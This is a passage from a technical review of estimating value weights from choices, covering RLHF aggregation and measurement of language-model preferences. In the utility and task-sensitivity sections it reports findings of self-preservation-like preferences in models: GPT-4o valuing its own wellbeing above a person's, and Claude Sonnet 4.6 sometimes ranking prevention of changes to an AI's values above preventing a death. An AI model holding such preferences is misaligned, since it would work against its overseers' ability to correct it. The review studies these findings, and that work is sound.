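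Smaller differences between answers would help in this case. If the new style were a tenth as different from the old one, 70% of people would gain 0.1, 30% would lose 0.5, and 48.1% would pick it. This is the near-tie calculation from earlier, which doesn't require symmetry. The developer would need to be able to vary the attribute in small steps, and would need about 2,700 choices to distinguish 48.1% from an even split by two standard errors.

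### Worst-case losses

Without such attributes, there is a limit to what any method can achieve. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case and with unlimited data. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone's choices follow a logit with the same scale $\lambda$. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

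$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

The proof constructs a population whose choices don't identify the best answer. For example, when $\lambda = 5$, 10% of users might get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer, while the remaining 90% get 0 from A and 0.044 from any other answer. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so no method can tell A from the rest, even though A has an average utility of 0.10 and the others average 0.04. With many alternatives, a method will almost certainly miss A and deliver about 40% of the achievable utility.

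| Scale $\lambda$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Less noisy choices make the problem worse, because a person who nearly always picks their favorite reveals little about how much they prefer it.

The last column applies when there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from its starting point. In practice, RLHF limits this distance, and the distortion of the pooled approach can then grow exponentially with $\lambda$. When no single set of rewards fits all the choices, the reward model is least accurate on pairs that are rare in the data. If the limit rules out the answers that are common in the data, the trained model selects among answers whose rewards are unreliable.

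*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without such a limit. It searches for a policy whose answers win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other permitted policy, and it assigns no scores to answers.

These bounds describe extreme populations. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. They found that copying a random labeler lost only a limited part of the achievable average utility, although its worst-case loss is unbounded. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility, which choices don't reveal.

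### What extra information about labelers adds

A developer can't recover average utilities from single anonymous choices without measured attributes, so *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* examines what the developer could do with more information.

Two linked choices per labeler reveal how much the utility gap varies across people, and the developer can use this variance to correct the predicted choice shares:

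$$E[\sigma(\text{gap})] \approx \sigma(\text{mean gap}) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\text{mean gap}) \times \text{variance}.$$

DPO omits the last term. In simulations, adding it brought the trained policy closer to the one that maximises average utility. But the correction accounts for the spread of utilities, not their skew, and the skew causes the pooled fit's error about the new style.

If representatives of every type label every pair, a developer can learn the average utility by keeping only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose that in a panel of ten, seven gain 1 from the new style and three lose 5. Multiplying their individual odds makes unanimous support $e^{7-15} = e^{-8}$ times as likely as unanimous opposition, and the exponent is ten times the average utility of −0.8. However, this panel would agree unanimously only about once in 10,000 tries. The paper proves that with more than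 three types, any consistent method that trains the policy directly has to discard the disagreements. A developer can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the average to relabel the data.

The researchers tested the unanimity method by training Llama-3-8B on choices by three simulated types of labeler with different preferences for response length. The share of test pairs ranked in line with average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The comparison favors the unanimity method because the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

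Repeated questions are another option, and Aiyer and Shao give a simple estimator for them. If a labeler picks an option $W$ times out of $d$, their estimated utility gap is

$$\Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1W\Big) - \Big(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{d-W}\Big),$$

where an empty sum counts as zero. Unlike the log odds, this is finite even when the labeler always makes the same choice, and its bias shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. For the new style, the average over labelers is still positive with four repeats but turns negative with five, so five are enough to get the sign right.

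Response times could make repeated choices from each labeler unnecessary. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a labeler accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and that evidence accumulates faster when the utility gap is larger. If response times are ignored, this model reduces to the logit. The paper derives a function of the response time that, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the choice, equals the labeler's utility gap on average. Averaging over labelers gives the mean gap, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice.

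The method was tested on choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated weights were about 4° from the average of the individual estimates, compared with 6° or 7° for the pooled fit. The method assumes the same threshold for every labeler, so it would misestimate the weights of a labeler who is slow over every choice.

### Whether average utility is the right target

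All these corrections aim at average utility, so their value depends on whether a developer should want to maximise it. The classic argument for doing so comes from John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are equal if people are treated alike. Aouad and colleagues rely on this theorem but acknowledge that it concerns utilities that describe choices between lotteries, while a reward model estimates utilities from choices between definite answers.

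*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a sensible target should not depend on the additive constants in people's utilities, because choices don't reveal them. The paper shows that, under some technical conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities meets this requirement. Maximising the utility of the worst-off person fails it, because changing the constants can change who is worst off.

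A weighted sum still requires a common unit for different people's utilities, and the methods in this section get one by assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise in their choices. If the minority in the example had a tenth of the majority's noise, the new style would raise average utility by 0.55, and the pooled reward model's higher score for it would have been correct.

Averaging utilities also gives people a reason to exaggerate, since claiming to care five times as much brings more influence. Copying a random labeler doesn't, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a pooled fit doesn't either if labelers choose without noise. Ignoring strength of preference therefore has at least one advantage.

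Maximising the average can also leave some people badly off. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual weights for 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Both the policy with the highest average utility and the pooled fit left some of them worse off than a policy that picked answers at random. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum utility for everyone and maximising the average subject to it. Raising the minimum lowered the average further, because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's utility.

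Other proposals replace the average with a different target. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes aligning a policy in proportion to the population's preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues propose *min-max regret*, which makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible. A group's regret is its utility under the policy that suits it best minus its utility under the policy the developer chooses. Adding a constant to a group's utility doesn't change its regret, but comparing regret across groups still requires a common unit.

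The table applies four rules to the new style, assuming equal noise.

| Rule | How often the AI uses the new style | Average utility | Regret of the 70% | Regret of the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the pooled reward | Always | −0.80 | 0 | 5 |
| Copy a random labeler | 51% | −0.41 | 0.49 | 2.57 |
| Maximise average utility | Never | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 17% | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

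Min-max regret gives each group the same regret but ignores the groups' sizes. If only 1% of people disliked the new style, always using it would raise average utility by 0.94, but the rule would still use it just 17% of the time. The result depends heavily on how small a group the developer is willing to treat separately.

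## Measuring the value weights of a language model

It is easier to collect choices from a language model than from labelers. An analyst can ask the same question a thousand times without the model remembering its earlier answers, and for some models can also read the scores behind each choice. The main difficulty is that changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter often change the answer. A careful measurement takes six steps:

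1. Fix the wording of the prompt, including the instruction to reply with only "A" or "B".
2. Describe the options by measured attributes and vary these independently across menus, for example with a D-optimal design.
3. Show every pair in both orders, each time in a fresh session.
4. Record the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" if they are available. Otherwise, repeat each prompt (20 times, say) and count the answers.
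5. Estimate the weights by linear regression on the scores, or by fitting a logit to the counts.
6. Report ratios of weights, then repeat the exercise with other wordings to see how far the ratios move.

### Why a one-token choice is exactly a logit

To produce its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then draws one at random. (Machine learning researchers call these scores "logits", which invites confusion with the logit model.) If token $i$ has score $u_i$, its probability is

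$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster prove that an agent with utilities $u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$ and standard Gumbel noise would choose with exactly these probabilities. For people, Gumbel noise is an assumption. For a model that answers with a single token, the sampling rule guarantees the formula.

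Suppose "B" scores 1.2 higher than "A", and other tokens have negligible scores. The model answers "B" 77% of the time at a temperature of 1, 92% at 0.5 and 65% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, this share approaches 100%. Temperature divides every score gap by the same number, so it changes the scale of the weights but not their ratios.

This equivalence does not show that the scores are a stable utility. Any list of positive probabilities can be written as a softmax by taking logarithms, so even a model with no consistent values makes each single choice by an exact logit. A utility requires a relation between prompts, which Buchanan and Foster write as

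$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i + \zeta(x).$$

Here $V_i$ depends only on the attributes of the option behind label $i$, the scale $\kappa$ is the same for every prompt $x$, and $\zeta(x)$ is the same for every option in a prompt, so it cancels. A model can violate these assumptions in many ways. For example, adding option C changes the prompt, so the model recalculates its scores for A and B, and IIA can fail between the two prompts even though it holds algebraically within each.

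### Position bias

Many models favour whichever option comes first. To remove this bias, the analyst presents the options in both orders and compares the score gaps. Suppose option X is worth 0.4 more than option Y, and the first position adds 1. With X first, the first label scores 1.4 higher than the second. With Y first, it scores 0.6 higher. Half the difference between these gaps is 0.4, which is how much more X is worth than Y, and half their sum is 1, which is the position bias.

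The correction works on scores or log odds but not on raw percentages. Here the model picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 35% when it comes second. The average is 58%, which implies a lead of only 0.32. If the first position added 4 instead of 1, X's average share would be 50.7%, and the implied lead would shrink to 0.03. An analyst who pooled the answers from both orders would then conclude that the model was almost indifferent.

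At temperature zero, a large position bias can completely hide the effect of the attributes on a model's choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* dropped four smaller models, partly because they kept choosing the first option, and Llama 3.2 3B did so every time. Scores are more informative because they still change with the attributes when the final answer doesn't. Buchanan and Foster could estimate value weights for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the dropped models, from its scores.

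Position matters most when the options are close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same position after the two options were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was better in every respect. It happened in 14% of ordinary trade-offs and in 42% of comparisons between options of nearly equal utility. Those close comparisons are also the most informative about exchange rates.

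Position bias can also vary between menus. Qwen 3 (8B) favoured the first option on one set of menus and the second on another. Correcting each pair separately handles this variation, but adding a single position constant to the choice model, as Buchanan and Foster did for proprietary language models, removes only the average bias.

### The risk weights of twelve models

Buchanan and Foster applied the full procedure to investments. In June 2026 they offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by an expected return of 2% to 18% and a standard deviation of 10% to 55%. They assumed the utility

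$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in percent. The *risk weight* $\beta$ is the exchange rate between risk and return, and a positive value means risk aversion.

For the seven open-weight models, they read the label scores once for each of 680 pairs in each order, corrected the scores for position, and regressed the score gaps on the differences in $\mu$ and in $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. The coefficient on $\mu$ is $\kappa$, and minus the ratio of the two coefficients is $\beta$. For the five proprietary models, they asked about 400 pairs in each order, 20 times each, and estimated the same ratio by maximum likelihood. They also tested two other wordings on the open-weight models, one in a compact table and one with neutral synonyms.

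| Model | Scale $\kappa$ | Risk weight × 1,000 | Compact table | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
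| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 4 | – | – |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.28 | 5 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 7 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 4 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.04 | 4 | – | – |

Every model was risk averse. With the original wording, the risk weight varied almost fourfold across models and the scale almost fortyfold, so comparing raw coefficients would be misleading. For example, Gemma 4's raw coefficient on risk is 19 times that of Llama 3.1 (8B), but its risk weight is half as large.

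A fourfold difference in risk weight changes how much extra return is needed to offset added risk. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with an expected return of 10% rose from 30% to 35%, the expected return would have to rise to about 11.1% to offset the added risk under Qwen 3 (8B)'s weight, and to about 15.2% under Ministral 3's.

When Buchanan and Foster replaced their designed menus with random ones, the risk weights changed by at most 12%. The scale rose by 7% to 47%, so $\kappa$ is not constant across menus, but most of that change cancels in the ratio.

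Rewording had a larger effect on some models. Ministral 3 was the most risk averse of the seven open-weight models with the original wording and fourth with either alternative. The risk weight of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell by a factor of 60 when the prompt became a table. The reported standard errors do not include uncertainty from wording. For Ministral 3, the standard error was 0.0003, while rewording moved the estimate by 0.007. The evidence that all these models are risk averse is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them by risk aversion.

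### Six tests of coherence

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether each model's choices fit a single utility at all, scoring each test from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a coherent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Gives all its probability to the labels on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through a tie as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
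| Transitivity | Prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Splits evenly between two copies of the same portfolio | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| IIA | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Reflexivity scored lower than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in 11 of the 12 models, although the paper calls IIA the weakest result. The paper regards the reflexivity failures as harmless because either label leads to the same portfolio, but the position bias behind them also decided 14% of the ordinary trade-offs.

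The scores in the table are not directly comparable. The monotonicity, continuity and transitivity scores depend only on the direction of a preference, while the reflexivity and IIA scores also depend on how far the log odds move. The IIA score is $2/(1+e^{D})$, where $D$ is the size of the change in log odds, so a model with a larger scale gets a lower score for the same change in utility. Gemma 4 had the worst IIA score, at 0.12, and Llama 3.1 (8B) the best, at 0.92. Their order reverses if we treat each average score as one typical shift in log odds and divide that shift by the model's scale. Adding the third option then shifts Gemma 4's preference by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of expected return, and Llama 3.1's by about 4.2.

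A shift of either size can reverse the choice between two portfolios that are close in value. An exchange rate estimated from pairwise choices may therefore fail to predict what the model picks from a longer list, even when a weighted sum describes the pairwise choices well.

### Recovering weights that researchers installed

Researchers can give a language model a known weight, which they can't do with a person, and check whether the method finds it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) so that the gap between the label scores matched a target utility. They then estimated the risk weights on menus they had not used in training.

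| Installed risk weight | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimates are off by 13% and 1.3%. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the targets are about 4 and 3.5 reported standard errors from the estimates. The check is still a success because the 13% and 1.3% errors are small compared with the differences between models.

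The check shows that the estimator works when the model's scores follow the assumed formula. The training pushed the scores towards that formula and also penalised position bias and violations of IIA, so the check can't show that an ordinary model has a utility of this form.

The training runs also confirm that the IIA score depends on scale. Three copies with the same target risk weight, trained at scales of 1, 2 and 4, scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50.

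### What noise means at temperature zero

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (February 2026) tested three models on 240 different dilemmas, each a choice between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. The noise term therefore represents whatever the listed attributes fail to explain across the dilemmas, rather than random variation between repeated answers.

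A large scale then means that a weighted sum describes the model's choices well. After standardising the attributes, the study estimated a coefficient on price of −13.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −1.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of this gap is a difference in scale, because Gemini's choices were almost perfectly predictable from the attributes. The ratios are easier to interpret, and the table gives them in Hong Kong dollars per night, with estimates for human guests from a 2015 study of a Hong Kong hotel.

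| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

All three models put more value on club access and free cancellation than the guests did, and less on the view. Some of the dollar values are extrapolations, because prices ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 dollars and so no dilemma could show a model paying more than 1,600 dollars extra. Reversing the order of the options changed the value of the view from 511 to 193 dollars for Llama and from 116 to 365 dollars for GPT-4o.

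The length of the description also affected the estimates. Cutting the prompt's explanation that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the estimated value of access. Adding a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer descriptions. The weight on "club access" also includes the effect of how the prompt describes it, which complicates the measurement.

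Mao and Zhao (June 2025) used the default settings in their immigration study, so their noise term combines randomness from sampling with variation that the nine attributes don't explain. Repeating some of the 10,000 choices would have separated the two.

Mao and Zhao fitted the same logit to the choices human respondents made in an earlier experiment. Employment plans mattered most to the humans and to both models. Compared with joining family, fleeing persecution raised an applicant's chance of selection by about 16 percentage points with GPT-4 and 12 with humans. Both models preferred applicants who used an interpreter to those who spoke broken English, which Mao and Zhao interpret as respect for procedure.

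They also say GPT-4's preferences are more pronounced than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4's choices may simply be less noisy. The comparison with humans has a further problem, because the human data pool many people who disagree, which flattens the fitted weights.

### Utilities for single outcomes

The studies so far describe each option by a few attributes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead estimated a separate utility for each of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They presented pairs of outcomes to 23 models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Each model answered 20 times per pair, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

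They fitted a probit-like model in which outcome $x$ has a mean utility $\mu_x$ and its own noise variance $\sigma_x^2$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility model's 1,000 parameters from about 9,000 pairs of outcomes. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger language models were more predictable and had fewer preference cycles. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

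This approach can compare outcomes that have no attributes in common, and it allows noisier judgements about some outcomes than others. But it doesn't explain why an outcome ranks highly, and it can't predict choices about an outcome that wasn't in the set. A consistent ranking also doesn't show that the model will work towards the outcomes it ranks highest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, found that the quality of models' work didn't improve when success would bring about an outcome they ranked highly.

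To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues had to bring back an attribute, quantity. For each good, such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b,$$

and then found the quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

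These rates are very sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries share the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $g$, the exchange rate is $e^{g/a}$. Suppose saving ten times as many lives adds only 0.5 to a model's utility. A gap of 0.5 between two countries gives a rate of 10 to 1. Yet with noise variances of 1, the model would pick one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 64% of the time. Halving the gap would cut the rate to about 3 to 1. A rate of 10 to 1 can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a mild one in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives.

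### Utilities under different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities stayed stable when the prompt changed. The rankings correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and option labels, and when a long software task preceded the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that none of these changes gives the model a different task to do while it chooses. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same kind of question, either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

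Across 50 outcomes, the rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, which supports the claim that models have a broadly stable ordering. But a high correlation is easy to reach when the outcomes differ as much in importance as nuclear war and small sums of money. Still, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the least stable categories included human lives, animals and the model's own survival. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions, compared with two in the video script and none in the other three tasks.

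Exchange rates varied more across tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. These figures probably overstate the effect of the task, because sampling error alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated each rate as a ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, so the rate can change greatly when an outcome's utility is close to that of "no change". The typical shift between two tasks was a factor of 1.55.

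They did rule out random variation as the whole explanation in a related experiment, in which models compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task shifted the comparisons significantly in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing. In the utility experiment, the bare question used in most studies diverged from the other tasks more than any task except the Reddit post, so it was not a neutral midpoint.

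Researchers disagree about which statistical model to use when a language model's value weights shift with context. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* uses an ordinary logit because one language model with one prompt is a single agent, so there are no differences between people to estimate. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that a language model is more like a diverse population, with a distribution of values that shifts with context. Both positions are reasonable for their own data, since an ordinary logit suits repeated answers to a fixed prompt, while an analysis of many kinds of task needs weights that vary by task, as a mixed logit lets them vary by person.

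### Models that reason before choosing

The exact equivalence with the logit applies only when the model's first token is its choice. A model that reasons first samples hundreds of tokens, and its final answer depends on what it has already written. If $r$ is a piece of reasoning and $g(r)$ is the gap between the label scores after it, the probability of answering "A" is

$$P(A) = E_r\big[\sigma(g(r)/\tau)\big].$$

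Suppose a model reasons before choosing, and the gap between its scores for A and B is 6 after half of its reasoning samples and −6 after the other half. The model picks each option half the time, but an analyst who reads the scores after one sample would see a nearly certain choice. Those scores mostly measure whether the model will report the conclusion it has just reached. Temperature also affects every word of the reasoning, so it no longer acts as a simple scale factor. An analyst therefore has to sample complete answers many times and estimate the weights from the final choices.

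Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives each model's position bias divided by the scale, which expresses it in percentage points of expected return. A positive value means the model favours the first option.

| Model | Position bias, one token | Position bias, reasoning first | Risk weight × 1,000, one token | Risk weight × 1,000, reasoning first |
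|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.5 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 3.9 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 2.9 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.0 | −1.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

All four models stayed risk averse, but each model's position bias grew, and Gemma 2 replaced Ministral 3 as the most risk averse. The models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

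Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, including a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five wrote up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. A second run with one-token answers showed the same broad patterns, so the sensitivity to the task doesn't depend on whether the model reasons first.

The standard protocol excludes many newer models. Buchanan and Foster chose models that could answer without reasoning, and the hotel study left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because it does not accept a temperature of zero. Estimating weights requires neither restriction. An analyst can collect repeated complete answers from a reasoning model, with the options in both orders, and fit the same logit to its choices. The analyst must then assume Gumbel noise, as in studies of people.

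## Separating values from beliefs and planning

A choice with uncertain consequences depends on what the agent expects as well as on what it values. A labeler who picks the milder drain cleaner may care a lot about burns, or may overestimate how often caustic cleaner causes them. Doubling the probability the labeler assigns to a burn has the same effect on utility as doubling the weight on a burn, so the choices determine only the product of the probability and the weight.

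The confound is easy to quantify for a medical diagnosis. Let $p$ be the agent's belief that a patient is ill, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm. Diagnosing illness has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and diagnosing health has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. For an agent that is indifferent between them,

$$\frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

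An agent that is indifferent between diagnosing a patient as ill or healthy at a 20% chance of illness treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it reports 20% while acting on a belief of 10%, it actually treats a missed case as nine times as bad. Observing more cases would show more precisely where the agent switches diagnoses, but not what it believes at that point.

Analysts can also use choices to infer beliefs rather than values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that took their goal as known, with 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The study then used the players' choices of where to serve to infer their beliefs about which serves win. To recover either values or beliefs from choices, an analyst has to know or assume the other.

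### Asking a model what it believes

Yamin and colleagues handled the problem by asking language models for their beliefs. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient and survey data, and the other two from probability models that clinicians specified. One prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. A separate prompt described the same patient and asked whether the model could decide, and what it would decide if it had to.

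In the logit fitted to the decisions, each action's utility is minus its expected cost. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.4, a noise-free agent diagnoses a patient as healthy when the chance of illness is below 10%, diagnoses illness when it is above 60%, and defers in between.

They also asked the models to state their costs, both in general and for specific patients. All four tended to state a higher relative cost for a missed case than the ratio that best explained their decisions. The table shows how often the lowest-cost action under each set of costs matched what the model did.

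| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model stated in general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Costs it stated for each patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Costs fitted to its decisions | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Fitted costs, prompt includes the model's own estimate | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted costs, prompt includes a reference probability | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
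| Fitted costs, prompt specifies the costs to use | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain the same decisions. But the fit has only three parameters, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the gaps of more than 30 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1. The gap was about 17 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Llama's fitted costs did hardly better than the costs it stated for each patient, and on heart disease they matched only 49.5% of decisions, compared with 68.0% for the stated costs.

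The score can be high even when the ratios are poorly measured. Some models deferred on almost every patient, so a very low deferral cost predicts nearly all their decisions, but those decisions reveal little about how the models weigh the two errors. When GPT-5 with high reasoning was given its own estimate, the fitted costs matched every decision. As with Agent 3 earlier, such choices only bound the ratios unless some are exact ties.

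### Changing beliefs without changing weights

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and estimated them again from the new decisions. They measured progress on a log scale, so a model that moves its ratio from 4 to 8 when asked for 16 has gone halfway. Most ratios moved in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

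If decisions combine separate beliefs and costs, an analyst should be able to change one while holding the other fixed and predict how much a prompt will reduce the losses from bad decisions. The researchers compared these predictions with the observed reductions.

| The prompt supplies | The prediction replaces | Correlation with the observed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The model's costs with the requested ones | 0.56 |
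| Costs | The model's costs with those fitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| A probability | The model's belief with the reference probability | −0.26 |
| A probability | The belief, and the costs with those fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

The correlation of 0.56 means the fitted costs helped predict where a cost prompt would be most useful. It rises to 0.91 when calculated with the costs the models actually adopted, so most of the remaining error came from models following the instruction imperfectly.

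For probability prompts, by contrast, predictions that changed only the belief correlated weakly and negatively with the results. When the predictions also let the weights on deferring and on a wrong diagnosis change, the correlation was 0.75. The models behaved as if they had become more averse to deferring relative to a wrong diagnosis, so a prompt meant to correct their beliefs also changed their apparent weights.

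Only 0.56 and −0.26 measure forecasts that an analyst could have made beforehand. The other two predictions use costs fitted to the decisions made after the prompt to predict the losses from those same decisions. They show that a logit with new costs describes the new behaviour well, which is a weaker result.

The change in fitted costs may have another explanation. Showing a model its own earlier estimate gives it no new information about the patient, yet this also changed the fitted costs substantially and raised the consistency score by more than 20 points for three of the four models. If the original decisions had already relied on that estimate, repeating it should have made little difference. Either seeing a number changes the model's value weights, or the model had been acting on a different belief from the one it reported, but the study can't establish which.

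### What the checks on beliefs can't exclude

Yamin and colleagues checked their results against several kinds of error in the reported beliefs. Averaging five reports per patient changed the typical cost ratio by less than 2%, and adding random noise that shifted beliefs by about 10% changed it by at most 2.5%. They also used beliefs from prompts that stated a cost function before asking for the probability. For decisions made under cost prompts, this changed the ratio of missed cases to false alarms by a median of 0.12 to 0.20 for three models and 0.59 for Llama.

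Two further tests checked whether the reported probabilities behave as beliefs should. The first was whether a patient's true condition helps predict the model's decision after controlling for the reported probability. If it does, the model is using information that its report leaves out. The second was whether a higher reported probability makes a diagnosis of illness more likely, as it should. For three of the four models, the plain question produced beliefs that did better on the first test than the question that mentioned costs. Results on the second test were mixed.

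A consistent distortion would pass all these checks. Suppose the odds a model acts on are always four ninths of the odds it reports, so it acts on 10% when it reports 20%, and on 31% when it reports 50%. Averaging five reports still gives 20%. The report still contains all the model's information, in distorted form, and higher reports still go with more diagnoses of illness. But the analyst would estimate a ratio of 4 instead of 9.

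If a model may act on a different probability from the one it reports, the analyst can report a range for the cost ratio. For example, if a model that reports 20% acts on a belief between 10% and 25%, the ratio lies between 3 and 9. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the general approach, which is to find every parameter value that fits the data, then add assumptions one at a time to show how far each narrows the set. Stating the probabilities in the question, as Buchanan and Foster did with investment risks, avoids the need for reports but assumes that the model acts on the stated numbers.

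### Sequences of actions

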